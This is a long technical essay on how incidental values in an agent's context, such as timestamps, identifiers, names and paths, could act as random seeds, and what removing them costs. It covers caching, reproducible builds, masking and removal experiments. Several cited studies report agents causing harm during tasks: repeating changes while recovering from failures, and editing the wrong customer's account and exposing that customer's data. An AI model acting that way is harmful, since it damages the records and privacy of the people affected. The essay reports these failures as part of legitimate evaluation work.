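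The prefix is still a string supplied for the purpose, but the model learned to use it through training instead of being instructed to. This is relevant to identifiers and hashes because it shows that a model can learn to let a meaningless string steer its output. However, the researchers had to put such a string in front of every training example, and the tasks were far simpler than a coding session. The experiment does not show whether ordinary training leads models to use the identifiers in real contexts in the same way.

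### Details that nobody mentions

Some of these experiments also varied details that the model had no instruction to use, such as the order of the options. Gu and colleagues asked the model to choose with equal probability from "left, right, up, down, fire", and it tended to pick "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list but kept the request the same, it tended to pick "left" and "right" instead.

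Misaki and Akiba compared their own method with one that relies on this sensitivity. They wrote 50 versions of the same request and shuffled the options, but didn't tell DeepSeek-R1 to pay attention to the wording or the order. This was the best of the alternatives they tried when every option was supposed to be equally likely, but it did worse when one option was supposed to come up half the time. Shuffling puts different options in the position the model picks most often, which evens out the choices but can't produce a particular uneven rate.

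A model's earlier answers can have a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues listed all the previous digits in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices became nearly evenly distributed, but it tended not to repeat digits it had just used. In the published examples, its reasoning described the list as irrelevant.

In these cases, the detail biases the choice, and there is no sign that the model calculates anything from it. The random-looking values in the March 2026 study of low-probability actions were more like seeds, but the researchers had told the models to act at a set rate.

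A tester could check for seeding more directly with a task that allows two equally good answers. The tester would place one of 50 random identifiers in the context, never mention it in the prompt, and replay each version 20 times. If the identifier has no effect and the model picks each answer half the time, two runs agree 50% of the time whether or not they share an identifier. If a fixed rule turns the identifier into the answer, runs with the same identifier always agree, while runs with different ones agree about half the time.

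## Cases where engineers removed variation for other reasons

Developers usually remove timestamps and random identifiers from prompts to save money. Other engineers have spent more than a decade removing the same kinds of values from software builds, so anyone can check that a program comes from its published source code. Neither group was worried about models using these values as seeds, but their work shows which values developers can remove at scale and what breaks when they do.

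### Why a changed token costs money

Before a model writes anything, the server has to process the whole context. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Prompt caching stores these numbers and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text.

The values a model computes for a token depend on the tokens before it. If the third token changes, the server can reuse its work on the first two, but it has to recompute everything from the third on, even though the rest of the text is the same.

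Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* explains how the server reuses work from earlier requests. The developer marks a point in the request, and the server stores its work under a hash of all the text up to that point. In one example, a request has five blocks of fixed instructions and a sixth with a timestamp and the user's message. If the developer marks the sixth block, the new timestamp changes the hash every time, so the developer pays to store the whole prompt with each request and never reuses any of it. Anthropic recommends marking the fifth block instead, which leaves the timestamp in the prompt for the model to read.

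In June 2026, reading cached text cost 10% of the normal input price, and storing it for five minutes cost 125%. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests, never more than five minutes apart. The table shows the cost of the system prompt alone over the session, as a multiple of the normal price of processing it once.

| Start of the system prompt | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same text in every session, already cached | 50 × 0.1 | 5 |
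| An identifier that changes with every session | 1.25 + 49 × 0.1 | 6.15 |
| Any text, with caching off | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| A timestamp that changes with every request | 50 × 1.25 | 62.5 |

A prompt with the changing timestamp costs about ten times as much as one with the session identifier. Replacing the session identifier with fixed text saves only another 1.15. Caching therefore gives developers a strong reason to move or remove values that change within a session, but a much weaker reason to do so for values that change only between sessions. A session identifier can still act as a seed, because each test run is normally a new session.

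### What Manus and Anthropic changed

Manus is an agent that carries out tasks such as research in its own virtual machine. Ji (2025), one of its developers, writes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the share of input served from the cache is the most important single metric for an agent in production. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and the model processes around 100 input tokens for each token it generates, so the price of input matters far more than in a chatbot.

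Ji describes putting a timestamp at the beginning of the system prompt as a common mistake, especially if it is precise to the second. The timestamp gives the model the time but prevents reuse of everything after it. Ji also warns that many programming languages don't guarantee the order of fields when they convert data to JSON, a common text format, so two requests with the same data can differ as text. Anthropic says Swift and Go randomise this order.

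Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (April 2026) lists three ways the company's engineers broke Claude Code's prompt cache: they put a detailed timestamp in the fixed part of the system prompt, ordered tool definitions randomly, and changed a tool's parameters. The company now monitors the cache and treats a low hit rate as an incident, much like an outage.

Only some of these fixes remove variation from the model's input. Putting tools and JSON fields in a set order does so without losing any information the task needs. When the time or a file changes, Claude Code instead adds the new information to the next user message or tool result. The earlier text stays the same, so the cache still works, but the model still sees the new value.

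A developer could also shorten the timestamp to a date. The cache would then work all day, and the prompt would lose the 16.4 bits of variation that came from the time of day. Within a session, this saves about as much on the system prompt as moving the full timestamp into a later message, so a developer who only wants to cut costs has no reason to prefer the date, which removes more variation.

Caching also affects when a harness should normalise a value. Ji advises against changing anything already in the context. If a harness replaces a timestamp in an old tool result, the server has to recompute everything after the timestamp. The harness can avoid this by normalising the value before it first enters the context and resending the same text in every later request.

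Manus also adds some variation on purpose. When it reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it tended to repeat similar actions because the context was full of them, so the developers slightly varied the wording, order and format of the entries in the context. Ji says this helps but gives no measurements. A harness can do the same and still allow exact reruns if it records the seed it uses to choose the variations.

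The cache can also help a tester find variation. Anthropic reports how many tokens it read from the cache for each response, and a hit requires identical text up to the stored point. A tester can start two sessions in quick succession and check how much of the second session's opening text came from the cache. A miss may mean that the openings differ, but it can have other causes, such as an expired entry or a prompt below the minimum length, which was between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens for most Claude models in June 2026. A test feature called cache diagnostics shows where two consecutive requests first differ.

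### A setting that moves the memory path

The memory directory's path in Claude Code's system prompt normally differs between machines. A company that runs many agents with the same instructions can set `excludeDynamicSections` to true in the Agent SDK. Claude Code then moves the path, and often the whole section about memory, into the first user message, so that all the agents have the same system prompt and can share one cache entry.

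Anthropic acknowledges that Claude gives slightly less weight to guidance in a user message and may follow the instructions about its memory less reliably. The company gives no figures for either effect.

The setting doesn't reduce the entropy of the context. The model reads the first user message before it produces any output, so a path there can affect everything it could have affected in the system prompt. Moving a detail limits its influence only if the harness adds it after the model has started work. For example, a clock reading added at step 20 can't affect the first 19 steps.

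### How much an identifier at the front costs

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) at PwC measured the savings from caching when an agent searches the web to answer research questions. They gave four models a 10,000-token system prompt and ran 40 sessions per model in each of four conditions. For the baseline, they put a new UUID at the front of the system prompt to represent products that put timestamps or user information there. The UUID prevented any cache reuse.

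The other three conditions used caching. One had no UUID, one had a UUID at the end of the system prompt, and one had UUIDs both there and after every tool result. The table shows the condition the researchers counted as best for each model. Latency is the time until the first piece of the response arrives.

| Model | Best condition | Cost saving | Latency reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | UUIDs after the system prompt and tool results | 79.6% | 13.0% |
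| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UUID after the system prompt | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UUID after the system prompt | 41.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | UUID after the system prompt | 45.9% | 30.9% |

Savings therefore ranged from 41% to 80%. The latency results were less consistent. With no UUID, GPT-4o took 8.8% longer to start responding than in the baseline, perhaps because the server spent time storing tool results that no later request would use. Gemini was 2.9% slower with UUIDs placed after the tool results.

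The model still read at least one random identifier in all four of the best conditions. Random identifiers later in the context made almost no difference to the cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cost saving was 77.8% with no UUID, 78.5% with one after the system prompt, and 78.1% with others after the tool results.

This is partly because the system prompt was long compared with the rest of the session. In a coding session that ends with 60,000 tokens of context, an identifier in the middle would also be expensive if it changed with every request, but not if it was added once and stayed the same. Lumer and colleagues measured only cost and latency, so the study doesn't show whether the UUIDs affected the agents' answers.

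The researchers recommend moving timestamps and session identifiers to the end of the system prompt if the agent needs them. This is good advice for reducing cost, but it doesn't limit what a model could use as a seed, because the values are still in the prompt.

### Reproducible builds

A build turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It is reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and environment gets the same file, bit for bit. Users can then check that nobody added anything to the published version. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) names timestamps as the most common cause of differences between builds, followed by the path of the folder where the build ran.

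To keep timestamps from varying between builds, engineers set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Build tools that support it write this date into their output instead of the current time. Projects often use the date of the last change to the source, which is plausible and stays the same each time that source is built.

Compilers can replace the beginning of a folder path with fixed text, or engineers can run every build in a folder with the same name. Archive tools can sort file names instead of taking them in whatever order the disk returns them.

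This works for nearly all of Debian. According to Levsen, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in forky, the upcoming release, were reproducible in May 2026, as were 98.3% of those that run on any type of processor. The test rebuilds each published package in an environment as close as possible to the original, using a record that Debian saved during the original build.

A second test deliberately changes the environment to find hidden causes of variation. In June 2026, the Reproducible Builds project reported 95.4% reproducibility in this test for forky on ordinary PCs. The two figures are based on different package counts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the extra variation. People who test models face the same choice between repeating a run as exactly as possible and changing details to see what depends on them.

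Debian's *Reproducible builds*, from its release team, lists differences between machines that should not change the finished package, including the system time, processor model, amount of memory, kernel version and order of files. An agent can read most of these values with an ordinary command, so a build's printed output may differ every time even if the package is reproducible.

Reaching this high share took a lot of work. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility, and the developers of the individual programs had to accept many of the fixes. Debian has also started blocking new packages that aren't reproducible and updates that make a reproducible package irreproducible. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

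Container builds rarely produce identical images unless engineers remove sources of variation. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub projects with a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container's file system, or image. Of these, 1,123 built successfully. Solarin built each of those twice on the same platform, and only 30 (2.7%) produced identical images. Setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` and rewriting file timestamps made the images identical for another 209 (18.6%). The remaining 78.7% still differed.

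Of the comparison reports for images that still differed, 78% showed differences in formatting or file order, 43% in system logs and 37% in caches or databases. Random data appeared in 9%. Many logs differed because the installer recorded when it installed each package, and changing a log file's date doesn't change the times inside it.

For a tester, the simplest solution is to build the image once and start every run from that saved copy, so that the logs and caches inside it are the same each time. The running container's host name, clock and temporary files can still differ between runs.

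### Deterministic containers

A deterministic container controls the information that every program inside it receives about the machine, so engineers don't have to correct programs one by one. Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues built one called DetTrace, which they describe in *Reproducible Containers* (2020). When a program requests the time, a random number or a list of files from Linux, DetTrace intercepts the request and returns a result that is the same in every run.

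| What a program asks for | What DetTrace returns |
|---|---|
| Time | A count that goes up each time the process asks |
| Process number | The next number in a sequence private to the container |
| Random data | Output from a generator with a chosen seed |
| List of files | The same names, sorted |
| Modification time of an existing file | 0 |
| Modification time of a new file | The next number in a sequence |
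| Processor details | A simple machine with one core |

With the same starting files and commands, the programs also print the same text, which matters for an agent because that text becomes the tool result. Random file names and UUIDs would still look random, but they would be the same in every run unless the tester changed the seed. A new seed would produce new values to test, and the tester could repeat that run by reusing the seed.

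Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace on packages from Debian 7, released in 2013 before Debian began working on reproducibility. Of 15,761 packages that built normally, 12,130 also built under DetTrace, and all of those were reproducible. Of the 11,958 packages that had not been reproducible before, DetTrace made 8,688 (72.65%) reproducible. The others needed an unsupported feature or took more than two hours.

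Of the 1,912 packages in this group that failed because of an unsupported feature, 876 were Java programs. Their threads kept checking whether another thread had finished, but DetTrace runs only one thread of a process at a time and never switched to the other. Another 302 used network sockets, and 79 tried to send signals between processes.

Builds took 3.49 times as long on average with DetTrace. The slowdown depends on how often a program makes requests to Linux. A program for comparing genetic sequences, which mostly calculates, took less than 2% longer. Training a small image model took 12 to 17 times as long because DetTrace couldn't use several processor cores at once.

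Giving every file a modification time of 0 turned out to be too simple, because a common program called `configure` creates a new file before a build and compares its time with that of an older one. If the new file doesn't appear newer, `configure` stops with an error. DetTrace therefore gives new files increasing numbers as their modification times, which hide the real date but still show which file is newer. A harness that normalises timestamps for an agent could keep their order in the same way.

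Agents would probably run into other problems that package builds don't have. DetTrace doesn't update a file's modification time when a program writes to it, because no tested package needed that. But coding agents constantly edit existing files, and the build tool `make` compares modification times to decide what to recompile, so it could skip a file the agent had just changed. An agent also couldn't download a package or open a web page from inside the container. If a user asked it to make a program faster, its timings would be meaningless, because the clock counts requests instead of seconds.

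A less strict version of DetTrace might be more useful. On the Reproducible Builds mailing list, its developer suggested letting thread scheduling, sockets and signals behave normally, since they probably wouldn't change most packages. DetTrace also set its clock to start at an arbitrary fixed date, and the developer agreed that the date of the last commit would make more sense.

Engineers can remove some sources of variation without a special container. *Literate Tracing* (2025), a paper on documents that include traces of running programs, notes that Git can use a fixed timestamp. Otherwise identical commits then get the same hash in every run. For less predictable programs, engineers can record a run and replay it, but the recording generally stops working once the code changes. This makes the method a poor fit for coding agents, since their work involves changing the code.

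### Masks in snapshot tests

A snapshot test saves a program's output and compares it with the output of later versions. If the output includes today's date, the test fails tomorrow even though the program still works, so developers mask such values before the comparison. Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, lets them accept any date in a particular field. Verify, a similar tool for .NET, replaces the first UUID with `Guid_1` and the next distinct one with `Guid_2`, so a reader can still see where an identifier repeats.

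Masking can also hide mistakes. A test that accepts any date will pass if an invoice is due in 1970.

Navarro Leija and colleagues used a mask of this sort to get a fair baseline for DetTrace. Without it, none of the Debian 7 packages matched between two ordinary builds, because the archive tool had recorded the time. After the researchers stripped the timestamps from copies of the finished files, 3,803 of the 15,761 packages matched (24.1%).

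Masking dates and identifiers in two agent transcripts makes them easier for a tester to compare, but the model had the original values in its context during both runs. To change what the model reads, the harness has to mask these values in each tool result before adding it to the context.

### What the model still reads

| Practice | Effect on the model's context |
|---|---|
| Moving a timestamp to a later message | The model still reads it |
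| Using `excludeDynamicSections` | The model still reads the path |
| Shortening a timestamp to a date | Removes the time of day |
| Setting the order of tools and JSON fields | Removes variation in order |
| Setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` | Removes build times from files made with tools that support it, but not from the clock |
| Starting every run from one saved image | Removes differences in the starting files |
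| Running commands in a deterministic container | Removes nearly all variation from their output, if the commands are the same |
| Masking transcripts before a comparison | None, since the run is already over |
| Masking tool results before the model reads them | Removes the masked values |

The last of these is probably the easiest to add to an existing agent, because many projects already have masking rules for their tests. But a snapshot test only compares text, while an agent may need the original value for its next command. If the harness replaces a record's UUID with `Guid_1`, it has to put the real UUID back when the model calls a tool to open that record.

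## Tests of what tasks lose when details are removed

The cleanest way to measure how much a detail helps is to run the same tasks with the same model, once with the detail and once without, and compare success rates. Few published studies do exactly that. Many remove far more than one incidental detail, and some also supply a substitute, such as a clock tool in place of a date.

### Dates

An assistant needs today's date to decide whether an event in its notes is still ahead. For *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in Chinese in which a user books an appointment, such as a health check or a visa interview, and keeps notes on how to prepare. The user later asks how to plan the evening. The notes and the question stay the same while the date changes. If the health check was a month ago, a good answer no longer tells the user to fast for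 it.

The researchers collected 940 responses from five models. In the basic version, the question contains no date, but the model can call a clock tool. The other versions supply more information. The table compares matched pairs of answers, all given after the appointment, and shows how many answers still treated it as upcoming.

| What the harness supplied | Pairs | Stale answers with only the clock tool | Stale answers with the extra information |
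|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time in the question | 118 | 71 (60%) | 28 (24%) |
| A clock reading already in the context | 124 | 73 (59%) | 32 (26%) |
| A note with both dates, stating whether the appointment has passed | 123 | 73 (59%) | 0 |

Replacing the date with a clock tool would therefore make answers noticeably worse on tasks like these. The models usually looked up the time. The four that show their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the question had no date. But when a model called the clock after the appointment had passed, its answer was still stale in 42 of 92 cases. In 116 responses, the model stated in its reasoning that the appointment had passed but still told the user to prepare for it.

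The models differed widely. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave no stale answers, while 20 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 24 answers were stale. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the appointment, and 25 of its 26 answers were stale.

The note worked best, which suggests giving the model only whether an appointment has passed instead of the full date and time. That yes-or-no fact carries at most 1 bit, while a date and time to the second carries 24.9 bits if runs are spread evenly over a year. However, the note in the experiment also contained the current date, so the result doesn't show that the yes-or-no fact would be enough by itself. As a side effect of the note, the model used words associated with completion in 102 of 189 answers, although the notes didn't indicate whether the user had attended.

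Removing a date from the prompt can increase the variation in the context. An agent that has to look up the date may call a clock tool, which commonly returns the time to the second, and that value varies much more than the date the developer removed. The four reasoning models called the clock in only 30 of 168 responses when the question already contained the date and time.

The conversations were artificial, and another model judged the answers. A second judge agreed with it on 366 of 379 labels for staleness, so the scoring seems sound. The answers were less stable, and only 35 of the 48 cases that Su and colleagues repeated several times kept the same label. A tester who removes a date and reruns each task once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the removal.

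According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which biased the results until Anthropic improved the search tool's description. It's unclear from the guide whether Claude took the year from its context or its training, so removing the date from the context might not have helped.

### Hours, minutes and the order of events

An agent needs to know the time, not just the date, to judge whether a share price from earlier in the conversation is still current. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement with and without a timestamp on every message. They changed nothing else, which makes this one of the cleaner removal tests.

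Their conversations cover 76 scenarios, ranging from stock trading, where information goes out of date within minutes, to looking up a regulation, where it hardly changes. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question, and asked people which response they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 samples on which people largely agreed.

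The score is the average of how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Adding timestamps noticeably improved larger models from OpenAI and some of the larger Qwen3 models, but most models just called tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary.

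Removing timestamps did little harm here because most of these models made little use of them. Timestamps appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning in fewer than 4% of samples. But when Cheng and colleagues trained several small models on part of the data, those models' scores rose sharply. A newer model may have learned to use timestamps, so a developer who finds that they don't matter should repeat the test after switching models. The score measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the agent completed a task.

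In another version, the researchers gave the models the length of the gap instead of the absolute time, which brought little improvement. The gap length is still a useful option for a harness, because "three hours since the last message" doesn't reveal the time of day. It would have to be rounded, though, since a gap measured to the second varies almost as much as a clock time.

Neither study compared a full timestamp with a date or a time rounded to the hour, so neither shows how much precision a task can lose before the agent does worse. The questions themselves give some guidance. To plan an evening around an appointment, an agent needs to know the day. It may need the hour to decide whether to check a hotel booking again, and the minute to decide whether to check a share price again, but it doesn't need the seconds for any of these.

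Some tasks need only the order of events. To find out why a server crashed, an agent may need to know that the disk filled up before the database stopped, but not that this happened on a Tuesday. If a harness shortens both timestamps to the date, and the events are in separate log files, the agent can't tell which came first. Replacing each timestamp with the number of seconds since the first event in the logs would preserve the order and the time between events. DetTrace preserved the order of file times in a similar way.

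### Identifiers

Removing long identifiers can improve performance. In a guide for developers, Anthropic advises returning names in tool results instead of low-level identifiers such as UUIDs. It reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks because Claude invented fewer values. The guide gives no figures, models or sample sizes for this claim.

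A name is shorter and more informative than a UUID, so either property could explain an improvement from using names. A plain number carries no meaning, so any improvement from using numbers must come from their simplicity.

Copying errors are probably part of the explanation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce 250 long random strings that resembled OpenSSH keys, which are files used to log in to servers. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

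| Model | Copied exactly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% |

In one published example, the model copied everything correctly except for a capital P, which it wrote in lower case.

These strings are longer than a UUID, so the error rates for UUIDs should be lower. If the strings were ten times as long as a UUID and every character was equally likely to be miscopied, GPT-4.1-nano would copy a single UUID correctly 97.9% of the time. In a session that required 50 copies, it would make at least one mistake about 65% of the time, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Aliases therefore probably help small models much more than the strongest ones.

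The strongest models have more trouble copying repetitive strings than random ones. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings made of repeated parts. The more exact repetitions a 1,000-token string contained, the worse the models did. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that frontier models copied random strings accurately and failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

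Wen and colleagues suspect that a model copies by searching the original for the last few characters it wrote, then writing whatever follows them. Those characters usually occur only once in a random string, but a repetitive string contains them in many places, so the model can lose its position.

If that is right, a harness shouldn't replace UUIDs with long, nearly identical placeholders, such as 31 zeros followed by a number. A short alias would avoid the problem. Version 7 UUIDs generated within the same minute could also be easier to confuse than fully random ones, because they often start with the same eight digits.

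Short aliases can make a model's mistakes harder to detect. If a model gets one digit of a UUID wrong, the result almost certainly matches no record, so the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. If it writes file-3 instead of file-4 and both files exist, the tool opens or deletes the wrong one without returning an error. Tests of aliases should therefore count actions on the wrong item as well as failed calls.

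Leaving an identifier out altogether works only if no later call needs it. Anthropic gives the example of a tool for reading Slack, the workplace chat service. A short response of 72 tokens contains only the text of a thread. A detailed response of 206 tokens also includes the identifiers for the thread, the channel and the user, and an agent needs the thread's identifier to fetch the replies. Anthropic suggests letting the agent choose the format with each call. The identifiers then enter the context only in runs that follow up on a message.

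Some identifiers exist to stop an operation from happening twice. For example, a payment service can ignore a second request that has the same identifier as the first. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code failed after making some of its intended changes. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent's attempt to recover did lasting harm, for instance by repeating a change.

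The researchers also ran a pilot in which the model supplied an identifier for each operation. This didn't detectably reduce the harm, because the model wrote a new identifier when it retried the same operation. The pilot covered only 17 episodes with one model, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it gives developers little reason to put such identifiers in the context. The harness can generate them and attach them to the request if it can recognise a retry.

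### Names

Researchers have tested replacing names mostly for privacy reasons, using tools that also remove much else. In the broadest of these tests, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once in their original form and once with placeholders. For example, every mention of London in a text became the same numbered location label, and Berlin got a different number. After the model answered, a program restored the original names.

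The table shows the scores of GPT-4o mini, from 0 to 1, and the average change across all five models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Task | Original | Placeholders | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from retrieved documents | 0.80 | 0.32 | −34.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 | 0.55 | −6.4 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | 0.88 | 0.83 | −4.4 |
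| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.81 | 0.77 | −3.8 |
| WMT 2014 | Translation into German | 0.30 | 0.27 | −2.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 0.24 | 0.21 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.77 | 0.74 | −1.8 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.74 | 0.72 | −1.4 |
| ARC | School science | 0.62 | 0.64 | −1.2 |
| MUSR | Reasoning about a story | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.61 | 0.60 | +3.8 |

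The HellaSwag and ARC averages understate the loss, because some models scored 0 on these benchmarks with or without names.

RGB and MUSR both have long texts full of names, but performance dropped sharply only on RGB when the names were removed. Across the benchmarks, the number of names did not significantly predict the loss. The two probably differ because RGB's questions about retrieved documents can depend on who or what a name refers to, while a MUSR murder mystery contains everything a model needs to know about the suspects, so it can be solved just as well if they are called person 1 and person 2.

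TruthfulQA scores improved for four of the five models. Deußer and colleagues suggest that removing names helped because names can trigger false associations from training.

Some of the losses have nothing to do with personal names, because the tool also replaced places, products and amounts of money. It hid the Earth and the Sun in a question about eclipses, and in another question it hid the two exchange rates that the model had to compare. Removing only people's names would probably do less harm, but this experiment can't show how much less. The experiment also used only models from 2024 or earlier and excluded coding.

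Scores depended on the type of placeholder. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels in place of names, 0.58 with broad categories such as "city", and 0.52 with the same marker for every name. The numbered labels still let the model tell suspects apart. Random strings worked about as well as numbered labels or slightly worse, but if a harness drew new strings in each run, they would give the model a better random seed than the names they replaced. Telling the model that names had been replaced made no clear difference.

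*Say Something Else* (2026) found a similar pattern. Across seven frontier models, replacing private information with pseudonyms preserved 98.5% of the unprotected text's usefulness, while leaving it out preserved 86.6%. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023), which studied models trained on pseudonymised text, found that the replacement method hardly affected classification but did affect summaries.

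The way a tool removes details can harm performance more than the loss of those details does. In *Tau-Eval* (2025), performance on detecting hate speech fell by up to 42% after a language model rewrote the texts to disguise who had written them. The researchers think the model's safety training made it reluctant to reproduce hateful text, so its rewrites removed the hate speech that the task was meant to detect. A simple search-and-replace for a known account name doesn't carry this risk.

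These experiments used ordinary prose, so they provide little evidence about coding agents, where the user name mostly appears as part of a folder path. The name rarely matters to a coding task unless the user asks for "my open issues" or "the commits I made last week". A consistent pseudonym then works only if the harness restores the real name before it searches.

Some developers put a user identifier in the prompt so they can trace requests later. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) notes that many providers have a separate request field for this, which typically holds a pseudonymous value such as a hash of the user's email address. Moving the identifier to that field removes it from the prompt and still lets developers trace requests.

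Hiding names can also make an agent more careful. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied how the displayed identity of other agents affects an agent's decisions. Hiding these identities from the model Minimax-M3 improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures of vulnerability in each of three harnesses). Failures of security awareness fell by 6.2 to 9.1 percentage points. However, tasks took 76% longer in the OpenCode harness, perhaps because the agent checked more for itself.

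### Old tool results

Tool results make up most of a long session, and several research teams have tested agents that lose access to older ones. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares ways of shortening the context of SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes bugs from public projects. One method, observation masking, hides old tool results entirely. Another has a model summarise them.

Both methods reduced costs, in most cases by more than half, without a significant drop in the share of bugs fixed. In three of five set-ups, the cheapest method also fixed more bugs than the agent with its full history. The researchers think this suggests that too much context hinders the agent.

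A test that finds no significant drop in performance after details are removed may have missed a real one. If an agent normally solves 70% of its tasks, a tester needs about 1,400 independent runs of each version, with and without the details, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%. Detecting a fall to 68% takes about 8,400 runs of each. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but most benchmarks still won't detect a loss of two points.

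A tester can instead set a limit on the loss in advance and check whether the data rule out a larger one. *Context Has a Price* (2026) used this approach to test coding agents that had extra file contents masked. The masked agents scored within 0.05 of unmasked agents at finding the code they had to change. The study also found that ordinary observation masking made sessions more expensive when cached text was cheap, because masking breaks the cache.

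These experiments removed entire results, including the useful parts. An agent that can manage without the full text of an old test run can presumably manage without the run's duration too. But a harness hides old results only after the model has read them. If a random file name influenced a decision at step 5, hiding the name at step 15 doesn't change that decision. The experiments therefore don't show what happens if a harness changes a result before the model first reads it.

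*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) shows that trimming a new tool result can do serious harm. The researchers set up a shop's database so that two customers matched the same search. When the lookup tool returned only one customer, or returned one and mentioned that there was another, many agents changed the record they could see. Some changed the wrong customer's account and revealed that customer's data.

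Showing every match reduced both problems, but it also put the other customer's details into the context. Even a partly masked list revealed a street name. In a later design, the agent asked the user for their street and passed the answer to the lookup tool, which checked it on the server. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as with only one matching customer, and the design prevented both kinds of harm as long as the user told the truth. A real shop would also have to verify the user's identity, because anyone who knows the street could pass the check.

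A developer who wanted shorter results might have seen the second customer's record as clutter. It is safer to shorten the values inside each record but keep the number of records visible, along with the details that distinguish them.

### Hashes, paths and seeds

For hashes, paths and seeds, the way a task uses the value already indicates much of what removing it would cost.

An agent can check out a commit only if it has the commit's hash or another name for it. Git accepts a shortened hash if no other object's hash in the project starts with the same characters. It also accepts relative names, such as `HEAD~2` for the commit two steps before the current one. An agent can undo its last change without a hash, but it needs one to tell the user which of 300 commits broke the login page, because the user will want to look that commit up.

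Agents usually use checksums for comparison, such as checking a downloaded file's checksum against the published one. An agent would reach the same conclusion if the harness replaced both checksums with labels, as long as equal checksums got equal labels. Removing the checksums would make the check impossible. Hashes in a lock file are also read by the package manager, so if the agent rewrites the file and copies a placeholder into it, the next installation may fail.

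The same problem affects any value that a harness changes inside a file. Many coding agents edit a file by giving the exact old text and its replacement. If the file contains the line `seed = 42` and the model sees a placeholder instead of the number, an edit to that line won't match the file unless the harness translates the placeholder back. Seeds in source code don't vary between reruns, so masking them risks failed edits for no benefit. Command output is safer to change because the agent doesn't edit it.

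The working directory can have the same name in every run. If the folder is actually called `/work/project`, the harness has no original name to restore. If the harness only displays that name and translates it in tool calls, the agent may write it into a script or a settings file. The script will then fail when somebody runs it outside the harness.

A process number matters when an agent has to stop a server it started, and a temporary file's random name matters when the agent has to open that file. A memory address seldom matters, except when a programmer is checking whether two variables refer to the same object, and even then consistent labels could replace the addresses.

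Masking the seed that a test runner prints could leave the agent with a failure it can't reproduce. Fixing the seed for every run avoids this, but the tests then always run in the same order, so the pytest-randomly plugin can't find faults that depend on test order. The plugin also accepts `last` in place of a seed number, which repeats the previous order and lets an agent rerun the failing tests without reading the seed or fixing it for every run.

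## One agent transcript cleaned, and the variation that is left

Suppose an online programming course gives each of its 1,024 students a copy of the same small web shop and a coding agent to work on it. Every night, the course software rebuilds each copy from scratch by committing the same five changes, listing the student as the author and midnight as the commit time. One student types, "The session expiry test fails. Find the commit that broke it and fix the bug."

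The harness adds three lines about the session, and the agent runs three commands. Slightly shortened, the context then contains this text:

```
Session: 7c1e4b0a-93d2-4f6e-8a57-2b9c6d10e3f4
Time: 2026-11-12 14:37:08
Working directory: /home/mkeller/shop

$ git log --oneline -5
e41b7d2 Shorten session timeout
9ac03f5 Add password reset page
27d8e61 Update dependencies
b50f9a4 Correct spelling in README
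3f6c1e8 Limit login attempts

$ ls -l src
-rw-r--r-- 1 mkeller mkeller 2318 Nov 12 14:37 login.py
-rw-r--r-- 1 mkeller mkeller 1094 Nov 12 14:37 session.py

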